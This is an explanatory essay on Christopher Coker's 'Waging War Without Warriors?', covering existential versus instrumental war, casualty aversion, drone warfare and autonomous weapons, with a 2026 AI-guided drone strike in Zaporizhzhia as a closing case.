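# Christopher Coker's "Waging War Without Warriors?" (2002): technology, risk and the end of the warrior

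## What is the book about, and what does Coker mean by a warrior?

*Waging War Without Warriors? The Changing Culture of Military Conflict* (2002), by the British political scientist Christopher Coker, is a history of how cultures fight. Coker argues that the West long fought through warriors, people for whom war was part of who they were, and that it is ceasing to produce them. War has become a tool of government policy. The people who wage it are turning into technicians, and Coker expects machines to follow.

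Coker (1953–2023) spent his whole academic career at the London School of Economics (LSE). He read history at Cambridge, took a doctorate at Oxford and began teaching at the LSE in 1982, according to MTSN's *Professor Christopher Coker (1966-1972)*, an obituary on his old school's website. He was an odd fit in the International Relations department. In the obituary *Christopher Coker*, Henriksen, a former doctoral student, recalls that Coker studied war "more in the spirit of an artist or a philosopher", always drawing on literature and philosophy.

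In his last years, Coker co-directed LSE IDEAS, the school's foreign policy think tank. After his death, it credited him with more than forty years as a professor, which seems to include his whole time at the school. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Christopher Coker*, an author's note from about 2004, calls him Professor of International Relations.

Coker's early books dealt with NATO, southern Africa and American power. In the early 1990s illness stopped him writing, and he spent much of that time watching the Gulf War on television. When he resumed, he took up a larger subject, what war means to the people who fight it. Henriksen first hears Coker's own voice clearly in *Humane Warfare* (2001), which is about the new ethics of Western war. *Waging War Without Warriors?* followed a year later. In 2013, a reviewer of Coker's *Warrior Geeks* for Global Policy's *Book Review* traced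 that book's philosophical landscape back to the 2002 volume.

Coker's book came out in September 2002, six months before the invasion of Iraq, and the date matters for its argument. In 1999 NATO had fought Serbia over Kosovo from the air and lost nobody to enemy fire. Record, in *Book Reviews* in the autumn of 2002, described a volume of essays on that war as being about Kosovo as a milestone in the way the United States fights. The American campaign in Afghanistan had begun in October 2001. The Western wars Coker had in front of him were short and relied mainly on air power, and the long infantry wars, with their patrols and roadside bombs, came later.

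### The plan of the book

The book has seven chapters. The first, "The Warrior's Dishonor", is named for its complaint that the warrior, once honoured in the West, has lost his standing. In "The Origins of the Western Way of Warfare", Coker goes back to Greece, above all to the heroes of Homer's *Iliad*, and to Rome, which turned violence into a system. A "way of warfare" here means the lasting habits and values with which a culture fights. "The Western Way of Warfare and the Modern Age" continues this history into modern times.

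Chapter 4, "The Death of the Warrior Tradition and the American Way of Warfare", is the book's turning point, and its title links the end of the tradition to the United States. Coker then turns to the non-Western world for two chapters, "The West Encounters the Non-Western World" and "The Warrior Tradition and the Non-Western Way of Warfare". These presumably cover Sun Tzu, the Islamic tradition and the Japanese kamikaze attacks of the Second World War, which the publisher's description mentions. In the last chapter, "Posthuman War", Coker predicts that machines, or people altered by machines, will take over from human fighters.

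The book is a comparison as well as a history. Coker sees the death of the warrior only in the West, and the chapters on other cultures provide a contrast.

### Existential and instrumental war

Coker's argument rests on a distinction between two ways a society can relate to its wars, which he calls existential and instrumental. According to a bookseller's summary, war in the past was existential, testing the bravery of individuals and a whole community's will to survive. In the West today it is instrumental, a tool of foreign policy that is separate from the society's values.

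A government fights an instrumental war to get something beyond the war itself. It compares fighting with other ways of getting what it wants, and judges the war by its gains and losses. If sanctions would achieve the same thing with fewer losses, it has no reason to fight. An existential war is hard to judge this way because fighting is part of what people want. It shows them, and others, who they are. They may therefore value having fought even if they lose, and may care little about a victory that somebody else won for them.

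Coker kept to this idea for the rest of his life. In *Debating the Future of War*, an essay he finished weeks before he died, Coker (2023) complained that people look for the roots of war in politics alone. He wrote that the existential side of war is about "lived experience" and the material and spiritual power that fighting gives to those who do it. He treated sacrifice as a further, metaphysical dimension. In his view, people see war as sacred more because of the willingness to die than because of the willingness to kill.

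*Does the West Still Need Warriors?* (Henriksen, 2008), a doctoral thesis that Coker supervised, has the most careful treatment of the pair. It puts wars on a continuum between the existential and the instrumental. Europe in 1914 lies far towards the existential end, since socialist workers and suffragettes set aside their own causes and joined the crowds cheering for war. Henriksen also notes that "instrumental" has two meanings. It can mean that a state uses war as a means to a political goal, or that the state concentrates so much on the means, its tactics and technology, that it forgets the goal. A state that does the latter uses war badly, and Henriksen thinks the American way of warfare has slid towards this.

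"Existential" is just as ambiguous. In one sense, a war is existential when a community's survival is at stake, as Israel's was in 1948. In another, it is existential when people find meaning in it, as the crowds of 1914 did, whether or not their countries faced destruction. The summary of Coker's book does not distinguish between the two, and the distinction affects what his evidence can show. No Western state had to fight for its survival in the 1990s, but we can infer little from that about whether its people could still find meaning in a war.

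### Afghanistan in 2001, seen from both sides

The publisher's description presents Afghanistan as the place where the two cultures of war met. An American planner in October 2001 would have aimed to destroy al-Qaeda's bases and bring down the Taliban government that sheltered it. The planner had aircraft, small special forces teams and Afghan allies, and wanted to use as few American troops as possible. Progress meant hitting targets and taking cities with few American deaths. If the Taliban had handed over Osama bin Laden and closed the camps, as Washington demanded in September, much of the reason for the campaign would have gone, and no planner would have regretted missing the chance to fight.

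A Taliban fighter of the kind Coker has in mind, by contrast, sees himself as defending his faith and his people's rule over their own country, and his reputation depends on how he conducts himself. Standing his ground has worth even if the position falls, so an easier or safer way to hold it would not give him everything he is fighting for. To him, a high-altitude bomber is worse than a strong enemy, because it kills him without giving him anyone to fight.

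This vivid contrast is between a staff officer and a man with a rifle, and officers everywhere tend to think in terms of ends and means. Taliban leaders had policy aims too. They wanted to hold Kabul and keep their government, and several Afghan commanders changed sides that autumn when the terms were good enough. The gap also narrows when the Americans in the comparison are fighters rather than staff officers. Henriksen mentions Pat Tillman, the professional footballer who gave up a multi-million-dollar contract after the September 11 attacks to join the Army Rangers. He also quotes a Marine sergeant who said "I can't wait" on the eve of the Iraq war. The sergeant had little interest in the cause but saw the war as a grand personal challenge, so his motives were existential even though the war was instrumental. Coker's distinction works much better for societies than for individuals.

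Coker also does not think that existential commitment alone makes a man a warrior. In *The Warrior Ethos* (2007), he set out to explain what makes an American Marine a warrior, and he refused the name to suicide bombers and al-Qaeda's fighters. According to Durodié's *Death of the warrior ethos*, his reason was that suicide bombers do not answer to a society. The Taliban fighter of 2001 is a harder case, since he served a government of sorts. But the later book adds that a warrior must answer to others as well as fight for himself, a condition missing from the simple contrast between existential and instrumental war.

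### Warriors and soldiers

A soldier is a member of a state's armed forces who fights under orders for a public cause. He may love war, hate it or have enlisted to pay for college. A warrior finds meaning in war and sees it as part of who he is. A person can be both, and most of the confusion in this debate comes from using one word for the two.

Henriksen judges Coker's concept of the warrior the strongest available but says it needs a clearer definition. He takes the terms agency, subjectivity and intersubjectivity from Coker. They mean roughly the fighter's power to act and answer for the act, his sense of himself, and his standing in the eyes of others. Henriksen defines the warrior more strictly, as a soldier whose commitment to war is "personal and existential", who wants to experience combat first-hand and excel at it, and who is ready to kill and die in it. Warriors are therefore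 a very small minority of soldiers. This definition fits a modern commando better than Achilles, whom Coker and Henriksen both treat as a model warrior but who belonged to no state's army in the modern sense.

American usage blurs the line further. In *Uncertain Warriors*, Fitzgerald (2023) describes a long US Army tradition of praising the citizen-soldier, which lasted even when the army was entirely professional. In January 2004, within a year and a half of Coker's announcement that the warrior was disappearing, the army began to build a programme called Warrior Ethos into training across the force. The largest Western army was now teaching all its members to call themselves warriors, which Henriksen describes as an aspiration and not a fact. The Combined Arms Research Library, an army library, put Coker's book on its reading list about the warrior ethos.

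An army can fight well with few warriors in it, partly because wanting to be in a battle is different from fighting hard once in it. Henriksen separates war, which is about policy, from combat, which is about personal survival, so a conscript who never cared about the policy will still shoot back. Training and discipline do much to make him effective, and much of what decides a modern campaign (supply, intelligence, air support) requires competence more than a love of battle. The journalist and historian Gwynne Dyer, whom Henriksen quotes, thought men who really wanted a soldier's life were so rare that they made up only a modest fraction of even small professional armies, mostly in the commando units.

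Warriors can also be a nuisance. After his commander insulted him, Achilles sat in his tent while his own side was losing. The strategist Eliot Cohen used that example in the *Atlantic* to argue that the United States needs soldiers rather than warriors. A critic replied in the *American Spectator* that a force does not have to choose. The critic has a serious case. The British general John Kiszely, whom Henriksen also quotes, warned, "Lose the warrior ethos and you lose the fighting power."

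The Battle of Mogadishu in October 1993 suggests that both men have a point. The American raiders came from Delta Force and the Rangers, and were about as close to a force of warriors as any Western state could have sent. They captured their two targets and fought their way out, with 18 dead and 73 wounded. Henriksen calls the raid a tactical success and a strategic disaster. Having warriors made a difference in the street fighting but could not make the policy behind the raid succeed.

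### The thesis as a chain of claims

Taken apart, the book's argument consists of three claims, each open to evidence of its own:

1. War has lost its meaning for Western societies.
2. The people who fight for those societies have become technicians.
3. Machines will take over from the technicians.

Coker's boldest claim is about what war means. According to the publisher's description, he finds that for the first time in history people no longer regard war as humankind's most revealing behaviour. This holds only if Western societies once saw war that way and have since stopped. The first condition requires considerable continuity between Homer's heroes and twentieth-century soldiers. ACOUP's *Collections* (2021), a series on a military history blog, uses the term "universal warrior" for the belief that the warrior's experience or values are basically the same in every age. If that belief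 is wrong, Coker cannot say that a single warrior tradition has ended. Useful evidence for the second condition is how Western publics behave when attacked and whether they still admire people who fight.

The claim about technicians concerns the fighters themselves, so one can check it against what they do all day and how they talk about it. The publisher describes future fighters as "divorced emotionally from the battlefield", which is a psychological claim. Job descriptions alone cannot settle it, because a pilot or drone operator may work at a screen and still remain troubled by the killing after work.

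The claim about machines is a forecast, and it depends less on the other two claims than the order of the chapters suggests. Armies might automate because their societies no longer care to fight, but they might equally do so because the machines are cheaper, or faster than an enemy's. A country fighting for survival would also have good reason to build such weapons, so their arrival alone would not show that Coker was right about the cause.

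## Why did Coker think the West was losing its warriors?

Coker traces the warrior tradition from Homer through Rome to its end in the United States. One explanation for its end, which he took up in other work, is that Western societies came to see death in war as a risk to manage.

### From Homer to the American way of war

Homer's heroes fight as individuals with names and families. Opponents in the *Iliad* often boast before they fight, and Henriksen notes that the boasting puts a fighter's whole ancestry at stake. Achilles knows that he can sail home to a long, obscure life or stay at Troy, die young and be famous forever. He stays for reasons that have little to do with Greek policy. Coker never gave up this model, and he titled a chapter of *The warrior ethos* "Achilles and the Warrior Soul".

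Rome brought what the publisher calls the "systemization" of violence. Its legions won through drill, engineering and supply as much as through courage. According to ACOUP, the Greek writer Polybius and the Jewish writer Josephus both seemed stunned by how many tools Roman soldiers carried on the march. One trained legionary could take another's place in the line, which nobody could do for Achilles, so a Roman army depended less on its brave men.

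The instrumental view of war is nearly as old as the heroic one. Henriksen, whose history of the warrior covers much of the same ground as Coker's, has a section called "Plato invents the soldier", in which he writes that Plato saw war merely as a tool for defending the state. Both attitudes therefore existed in Greece by the fourth century BC, so Coker's history has to be about which of them had more prestige, which is harder to measure than a simple switch from one to the other.

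Henriksen argues that the warrior survived modern industrial war, even though it made killing impersonal. He finds one warrior type in the German stormtroops of the First World War, as the writer and officer Ernst Jünger described them. He finds others in the citizen who takes up arms for his country and in today's special forces.

"The American way of war" usually means a preference for firepower and technology over manpower, which Henriksen discusses under the heading "War by technological instruments". A rich country that can send a shell or an aircraft instead of a man will often do so, and the man's personal qualities then matter less to the result. But this preference can't be the whole explanation. The United States fought the Second World War with an enormous supply of machines and still suffered 291,557 battle deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *American War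 and Military Operations Casualties* (2020).

### Sun Tzu, Islam and the kamikaze

Japan is a stronger example of the same point. In 1944 it had aircraft carriers and modern fighter planes, and its commanders still sent kamikaze pilots to crash into American ships. Advanced weapons did not rule out a culture of sacrifice, which helps Coker's argument because it suggests that the decline of the warrior in the West had a cultural cause and did not simply follow from industry. The Islamic tradition can also support his argument, since a believer who regards death in a just war as martyrdom does not see it only as a loss.

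Sun Tzu fits much less well. *The Art of War*, the Chinese treatise that bears his name, ranks subduing an enemy without a battle above winning one, warns rulers about the expense of long campaigns, and recommends deception throughout. Few works on war are more instrumental. Unlike Homer's heroes, Sun Tzu avoids the open fight, but a cost-conscious American planner would find him congenial and be appalled by the kamikaze pilot. If the non-Western world contains both, it can't be treated as existential in contrast to an instrumental West.

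Even the kamikaze attacks had an instrumental side. Japan's navy turned to them to hit ships when its ordinary air attacks were failing. A pilot might find meaning in his death while his admiral was concerned with how many carriers were left. The comparison therefore supports the modest conclusion that modern technology and existential war can coexist for a while, and that something besides technology must explain why they stopped coexisting in the West.

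### Vietnam and the risk society

The usual explanation is the Vietnam War. Sebastian Kaempf's *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* draws on Coker's book and gives a fuller account of the change in the United States. Kaempf argues that Vietnam discredited the causes for which Americans had accepted earlier losses, such as containing communism and spreading liberty. The armed forces then rebuilt themselves on the assumption that the public was averse to casualties. They ended conscription in 1973, invested heavily in precision weapons, and in the 1980s adopted the Weinberger Doctrine, a set of tests for using force. Kaempf reads the doctrine as assuming that public support depended on keeping American deaths low.

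The 1991 Gulf War was the first full trial of the new approach. American aircraft and missiles struck Iraqi forces for weeks before a four-day ground campaign. President George H. W. Bush declared that the spectre of Vietnam had been buried in the desert. Kaempf disagrees, because the fear of repeating Vietnam had shaped how the generals fought.

In 1995 the strategist Edward Luttwak called this kind of fighting "post-heroic" warfare. He attributed much of the change to smaller families, because he thought parents with one or two children would not accept the loss of a son the way parents of large families once had.

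Kaempf prefers a broader explanation, drawn from the sociologists Ulrich Beck and Anthony Giddens, among others. Modern life first pulled people out of their religious communities but gave them new attachments they would die for, above all to nations and ideologies. From about the 1970s these attachments weakened too, and nothing comparable replaced them. People were left to look after their own lives and health, without a larger cause that made sense of losing them. Politics, which had mostly been a contest over goods such as jobs and income, increasingly became one over who has to bear which dangers. Beck called the result a "risk society", and in such a society a soldier's death looks like a failure of management.

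Coker used the same ideas, and in 2002 he also published a paper on NATO and the management of risk. Later, in a passage that *Death of the warrior ethos* quotes, he asked how a society copes with death when it "no longer dreams of eternity". He thought that treating death purely as a risk to avoid takes the significance out of both death and life.

A simpler explanation for the West's fear of casualties in the 1990s, though, is that little was at stake. American survival did not depend on Kosovo, and a government would accept very few deaths in a war like that, however brave its citizens were. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which began after September 2001, mattered more to Americans and are a better test of Coker's argument.

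### Checking the casualty figures

Kaempf's evidence starts with Kosovo, where NATO aircraft flew more than 37,000 sorties in 78 days and no American died in combat, although two helicopter pilots died in a training accident in Albania. In Afghanistan, he counts 40 American deaths between October 2001 and the end of March 2002, only 8 of them in combat. The Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan Casualties* (2011) lists 11 deaths for 2001 and 49 for all of 2002. Those totals are consistent with Kaempf's count of 40, but they can't confirm it or his figure for combat deaths.

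Kaempf gives 139 American deaths in the Iraq War between the invasion on 19 March 2003 and President George W. Bush's "Mission Accomplished" speech on 1 May, and says that 31 were combat-related. The combat figure is wrong. The Department of Defense's *Operation Iraqi Freedom (OIF) U.S. Casualty Status* (2010) also gives 139 deaths up to 30 April, but lists 109 as killed in action and 30 as non-hostile. Kaempf probably swapped the categories. An early count by the Congressional Research Service (2003) also shows that most of the deaths were hostile. Subtracting the deaths since 1 May from its totals leaves 114 hostile deaths out of 136.

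Friendly fire can't easily explain Kaempf's lower number. Official counts include most friendly-fire deaths under "hostile", but 78 of the 109 hostile deaths would have to be friendly fire to bring the figure down to 31. Enemy action and friendly fire together caused nearly four-fifths of the deaths in the invasion, whereas Kaempf's figure is less than a quarter.

Part of his argument survives the correction, because 139 deaths is still a small number for the overthrow of a government. But the correction weakens his claim that American forces toppled Saddam Hussein at "virtually no threat" from the enemy, and his more general claim that accidents and friendly fire caused most American deaths in most of these wars. The general claim was plausible for the Gulf War, in which fewer than half the deaths were hostile. It would be hard to defend for the long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, given the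 figures in the Department of Defense's *Casualty Status* (2025). In the table below, the figures up to 1991 come from the Congressional Research Service and the later ones from the Department of Defense.

| War | US military deaths | Battle or hostile deaths |
|---|---:|---:|
| Second World War | 405,399 | 291,557 |
| Korea | 36,574 | 33,739 |
| Vietnam | 58,220 | 47,434 |
| Gulf War, 1990–91 | 383 | 148 |
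| Iraq, 19 March–30 April 2003 | 139 | 109 |
| Iraq, March 2003–August 2010 | 4,419 | 3,482 |
| Afghanistan, October 2001–December 2014 | 2,219 | 1,833 |

Kaempf argues that these later losses don't refute the idea of riskless war, because they remain low by historical standards, especially for such long wars. He is right about the comparison. About 600 Americans died each year in Iraq and about 12,000 each year in Korea, though the forces in Korea were also much larger.

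Deaths are an imperfect measure of danger, however, because armies have become better at saving the wounded. By May 2010, for every American killed in action in Iraq, about four had suffered wounds that kept them off duty for more than 72 hours. The Second World War figure was 2.3 non-mortal wounds for each battle death. The definitions don't match exactly, but the difference suggests that risk has fallen less than deaths have.

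More importantly, casualty aversion is an attitude, and a low death toll doesn't show how many deaths a country would have accepted. The United States kept fighting in Iraq after thousands of deaths, and in Afghanistan the yearly toll rose from 49 in 2002 to 499 in 2010. Kaempf himself acknowledges that the army called for more combat risk in its 2006 counterinsurgency manual because commanders thought they would lose in Iraq without it. The army thus put its soldiers in greater danger for an instrumental reason, which counts against the idea of a society that will not risk lives but is consistent with Coker's claim that the West treats war as a tool.

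Low losses are also a poor guide to whether an army has warriors. Kaempf counts only 214 CIA and special forces personnel on the ground in Afghanistan when the Taliban regime collapsed in November 2001, and Henriksen would look for warriors in those units. Kaempf compares the war to the Battle of Omdurman in 1898, where a British-led army with machine guns killed some 11,000 Sudanese and lost 48 men. Victorian Britain was not a risk society, and it admired martial heroes. The West was therefore killing at little risk to its own soldiers long before Vietnam, while still celebrating warriors.

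### Was there one Western tradition?

Coker's account is also weak at its beginning. Bret Devereux, the ancient historian who writes ACOUP, argues that most of the men who fought for Greek cities and for Rome were soldiers rather than warriors. Henriksen counts every warrior as a soldier, but Devereux sees no real overlap between the two, because a warrior remains one in peacetime while a soldier can go back to being a civilian.

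Greek and Latin usage supports him. Greek poets had words for "warrior", but the ordinary word for a soldier was *stratiotes*, from *stratos*, an army. The Romans called their soldiers *milites*, a word for men put together in a body, and only rarely *bellatores*, warriors. ACOUP adds that a Greek hoplite, or heavy infantryman, generally stood in line beside relatives and neighbours, and held his ground partly because he would have to face them at home afterwards.

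Devereux is criticizing the novelist Steven Pressfield, who believes in a timeless warrior ethic, and does not name Coker. Pressfield thinks the ethic is still available to everyone, whereas Coker thinks that cultures fight differently and that one of them, the West, has changed. Devereux would agree that cultures differ, since his series finds that almost everything about how people fight varies by culture, place and period. But that finding conflicts with Coker's view that a single tradition runs from Homer through Rome to the modern West.

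Devereux also undermines the idea that organised violence is a Western speciality. A Sumerian relief from around 2500 BC shows soldiers behind a wall of shields. Rome, China from the Han dynasty onward, Japan from the Sengoku period and early modern Europe all had armies that used drill to bind men together. Medieval Europe had a warrior class in its knights, and so did Japan in the samurai, who began as attendants of the court aristocracy and eventually took power from it. Devereux gives this takeover as a reason for free societies to want soldiers and no warriors, so he would welcome the disappearance that Coker describes.

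The phrase "Western way of war" owes much to another classicist, Victor Davis Hanson, who traces a preference for decisive infantry battle back to the hoplites. According to Kaempf, Hanson saw modern American warfare as the end of that Greek tradition. Greek infantrymen despised the archers of the Persian army, who could kill with little risk to themselves, and Hanson thought the Americans had acquired the same "wish to kill but not to die". Hanson's Greek hero, however, is the citizen in the ranks, while Coker's is the champion who fought in front of them.

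The military historian John Lynn attacked Hanson's version in *Battle* (2003). He argued that Western armies have fought in too many different ways, and under too many ideas of war, to form one continuous tradition. The objection applies equally to the line Coker draws from Homer. In *Military Orientalism* (2009), the strategist Patrick Porter criticised the much wider habit of treating Eastern fighters as bound by an ancient culture. He argued that fighters borrow from their enemies and drop old customs when they need to win. Coker's contrast between Western and non-Western war is close enough to that habit for Porter's criticism to apply.

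The best defence of Coker is that he is writing the history of an ideal, which can exist without most people living up to it. Few Greeks were like Achilles, but many grew up on stories about him, and Plutarch reports that Alexander the Great slept with the *Iliad* under his pillow. The tradition doesn't have to be unbroken either, since later generations can revive an ancient model from books after centuries of neglect. As ACOUP points out, early modern Europeans built their armies partly on what they had read about Greece and Rome.

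This defence weakens Coker's evidence, because if warriors were always a minority, their small number in a modern army is no sign of decline and casualty figures are barely relevant. Coker would have to show that Western societies stopped admiring warriors, and the armies' renewed interest in Greece and Rome shows that admiration can return.

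## What is posthuman war, and what happens to human agency in it?

Coker forecast a "posthuman war" fought by technicians and machines with no emotional tie to the battlefield. The term can mean that people kill from far away, that armies alter their fighters with drugs and implants or wire them into a network, or that commanders leave the choice of target to a machine.

These changes affect agency in different ways. A drone pilot in Nevada still chooses, acts and is responsible for the result. A soldier on a drug that suppresses fear also acts, but the choice is less clearly his own. When a missile's software selects which ship to hit, no person makes that choice, and someone has to work out who is responsible for it.

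The United States had been firing missiles from drones in combat for less than a year when the book came out, so Coker's detailed reasoning about these technologies comes from later work. After a more hopeful book in 2004, *Warrior Geeks* (Coker, 2013) examined three changes: cybernetic systems through which the military could read and mould soldiers' thoughts and emotions, robots fighting alongside people, and drugs that re-engineer the fighter. *Still 'the human thing'?* (Coker, 2018) takes its title from the Greek historian Thucydides's description of war. Coker thought the description fitted partly because war marks the people who wage it. Even the bravest soldiers may be traumatised, and they can usually understand their enemies or even pity them.

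### Killing from a distance

Redhead's (2013) review of *Warrior Geeks* praised Coker's picture of how banal a drone crew's life is. The crew go to work at an "office" in the back of a truck and guide an aircraft over Afghanistan, 7,000 miles from home. They are technicians of the kind Coker forecast, and they run almost no bodily risk, which suits a government averse to casualties. But they still decide, fire and answer for what they do, so distance alone takes away little of their agency. Most of the evidence goes against the claim about their feelings.

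Joseph Chapa, who wrote *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* (2022), has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford and logged more than 1,400 hours as a Predator pilot and instructor, according to Prosthetic Gods' *Retired Predator Pilot Reflects on Autonomous Weapons*. A target may be 8,000 miles from the pilot, but the pilot sees it on a screen eighteen inches away, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Is Remote Warfare Moral*. Crews also have to keep watching after the explosion, and *The War You Never Leave* (2025) describes them watching survivors bleed and people gather bodies into blankets.

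Drone crews do develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), though apparently less often than troops who deploy. *The War You Never Leave* cites a study in which 4.3% of participating US Air Force drone operators reported moderate to severe symptoms. The comparable range for service members returning from deployment was 10–18%, while the rate for drone operators in military records was below 1%. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review by Chinese military doctors, report a figure of 8.2% within 24 months for US Army drone operators. They also write that operators have PTSD as often as some combat troops, or more often, but the one large study they give a figure for suggests that operators have it less often.

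Low rates of diagnosed PTSD could mean that distance protects crews, that crews hide their symptoms, or that doctors don't make the diagnosis because nobody threatened the operator's life. Guilt is better evidence on Coker's point. Xue and colleagues report more guilt, shame and brooding among crews who carry out strikes than among those who only watch, although the two groups' rates of diagnosed PTSD may not differ. People who felt like cogs in a machine would have less reason to feel guilty, so these crews apparently regard the killing as their own act.

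The studies behind this picture are small. *A thematic analysis of the moral injury* is based on interviews with ten members of Reaper drone crews. *A PlayStation mentality to killing* (2024) is based on eleven respondents, some of them scholars rather than crew. The US defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a new study of the question, according to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*.

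Remote crews do lose standing. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *Mental Health Implications of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Career Field* describes colleagues who look down on them as "inferior" to the crews of manned fighters and bombers. Coker's warrior depends on how others see him, so this stigma supports Coker's argument better than any PTSD figure does.

Chapa thinks distance changes martial virtue rather than removing it. Kuennen (2023), in a review also titled *Is Remote Warfare Moral?*, explains why. Soldiers may kill because they defend a community against an unjust threat, so the qualities they need are whatever that defence requires. An infantryman at Gettysburg and the sensor operator of a Reaper need different qualities. Chapa also considers what he calls the judgment gap, the distance between the point where a person decides and the place where the decision takes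 effect. He thinks it is small for a drone crew, because they watch the target live and make the final decision themselves. Being safe may even help them think, and he gives examples of crews who pushed back against requests for dubious strikes.

The weak spot is the definition of martial virtue. If it is whatever the defence of a community requires, no technology could remove it, and a good programmer would have it too. Courage is the hard case. The philosopher Jesse Kirkpatrick argued that critics of drones focus too much on bodily injury and overlook psychological and moral danger. In his reply, *Martial and moral courage in teleoperated warfare*, Robert Sparrow calls Kirkpatrick's argument the most thorough attempt so far to show that drone operators can display martial courage.

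Chapa seems right that drone crews keep their agency, and a pilot who refuses a bad order can certainly show moral courage. Coker also seems right that the job offers little to a warrior, who wants combat as a test of himself and will find little of that test operating a drone from the back of a truck. But Coker's point also applies to earlier forms of warfare. Weale's *The Drone Delusion*, an army officer's sceptical review of *Warrior Geeks*, noted that bomber crews were remote too.

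### Altering the fighter

In 2018 Coker, citing a 2011 newspaper report, described how the military monitored drone pilots' brain rhythms, heart rates and eye movements to check that they were paying attention. If a pilot seemed stressed, the system could take control from him and give it to somebody else. The practice is intrusive, but it preserves human agency by moving the decision from one person to another, much as an officer might relieve an exhausted sentry.

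Moulding the fighter's mind goes further. Coker pointed to plans at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to improve soldiers through drugs, brain implants and changes to the body. An implant might deliver information straight to the brain instead of to a screen. Antoine Bousquet, who reviewed *Warrior Geeks* for Global Policy, explains that Coker feared the soldier would become one node in a network, and only the network would count. The soldier would lose his independence, his comradeship with other soldiers and his respect for the enemy.

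Coker (2013), in *The Coming of 'Killer Robots'*, traced the motive to a wish "as old as war itself" to take courage, fear, cruelty and remorse out of fighting. This worried him. If a pill removes fear, holding a position no longer takes courage, and a fighter who can't feel remorse may not think he has anything to answer for.

But armies have long altered their soldiers. British troops in the First World War drank rum before attacks, and several armies handed out amphetamines in the Second. Few people would say that those men were not responsible for what they did. Whether a soldier has been altered probably matters less than whether he agreed to the treatment, can stop it, and can still refuse an order. An implant that let a commander adjust a soldier's mood during a battle would fail all three tests. Night-vision goggles would pass them, and most real cases fall in between.

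Coker's 2018 article also has the best argument against his own fears, because it implies that a machine can enlarge a fighter's agency as well as shrink it. Following the French sociologist Bruno Latour, Coker treated tools as part of agency because they make some actions possible and others impossible. Women could hunt with spear-throwers about as well as men, he wrote, but the bow demanded more upper-body strength and helped to turn war into a male activity. He thought new technology was now bringing women back. The US forces, which were 15% female, had opened combat roles to them in 2016.

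Coker also expected some of the hardware too soon, including the Talos suit, powered armour inspired by the *Iron Man* films. US Special Operations Command gave up on the complete suit in 2019.

### Leaving the choice to a machine

Coker worried less about superintelligence than about handing life-and-death decisions to machines "not nearly as intelligent as ourselves", which he thought might be the real danger. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he distinguished competence from comprehension. A modern lift, for example, plans its trips well without understanding anything.

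The roboticist Ronald Arkin takes the opposite view, which Coker considered fairly. People at war take revenge, panic, misread unclear orders and sometimes enjoy killing. A robot would do none of this, so Arkin hopes that a machine with built-in ethical rules could obey the laws of war better than a soldier. Coker replied that moral agency needs emotion, empathy and imagination. In a later note for T.wai, *War and the coming of Artificial Intelligence*, he called machines "actors, not agents" because they have no aims of their own, never ask what a war is for, and can't weigh winning against acting rightly. *AI and the future of IR* similarly concludes that present-day machines lack the "reflexive autonomy" needed to bear duties.

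Both men could be right, since Arkin is predicting how many crimes an army would commit and Coker is concerned with who answers for them. Robots might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers do and still make it harder to find anyone to hold responsible for the ones they do commit.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. Kramer (2026) reported the attack in the New York Times on 24 August, in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. An analyst told him that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians.

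Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that particular station. It navigated by matching its camera images with stored images of the terrain. Near the station, its software searched for a type of object it had been trained to recognise, most likely propane tanks. Both functions ran on a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that the American company Nvidia sells to students and developers for a few hundred dollars.

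The evidence comes mostly from Ukrainian officials and experts, who aren't neutral, but it is fairly specific. The drone had no antenna. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), it flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. Investigators could read the terrain images and the code because they weren't encrypted. Times reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the newspaper didn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three.

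Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, described the Russian drones as "completely beyond the control" of their operators. Sparrow, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, is less sure. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he points out that people chose the petrol station and the type of object, which left the drone little to choose. He adds that the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar and then dives at it, has long worked in a similar way. If an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action, the Harpy and the Russian drone both qualify, so a weapon can meet that definition with very little autonomy.

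The operators gave up control over the last part of the flight. A pilot with a live picture might have seen a young woman running and turned away, or at least have missed the wall. In Chapa's terms, the judgment gap had grown from a moment to the whole flight. How much that matters depends on the pilot, since thousands of Ukrainian civilians have died in ordinary Russian airstrikes. Still, someone who can see the victims can decide not to strike, and nobody could make that decision once this drone was in the air.

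Even without a radio link, somebody was responsible for the attack, because somebody decided to send explosives at fuel tanks in a city. Moffett thinks that treating all such tanks as targets probably amounts to a war crime. The political theorist Elke Schwarz would want more than a legal culprit. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in the journal Ethics & International Affairs in September 2026, she traces "responsibility" to a Latin root that means to pledge something in return. She therefore treats responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force have to treat the people it affects as human beings instead of data points. She thinks the fashionable phrase "responsible AI" risks stripping the idea of this meaning, because it mostly covers whether a system complies with the law.

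Her view is close to Coker's, and it explains why Zaporizhzhia is disturbing even if a court could identify the guilty. But it is a demanding standard, since an artillery crew firing at map coordinates in 1916 didn't face the people they killed either.

In *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), the sociologist Anthony King argues that armed forces use AI mostly alongside people, to sift data for intelligence, planning and targeting, and that they rely on technology companies to supply and maintain it. He calls the result a "military-tech complex" and thinks talk of killer robots misses this change, which he considers the main one. Moffett also regards AI-assisted targeting as a larger issue than killer robots. He reports that Maven, an American system, has helped to generate more than 1,000 targets a day. One officer checking them around the clock would have less than a minute and a half for each.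 In practice several people share the work, but a person can still formally approve a strike without having time to judge it.

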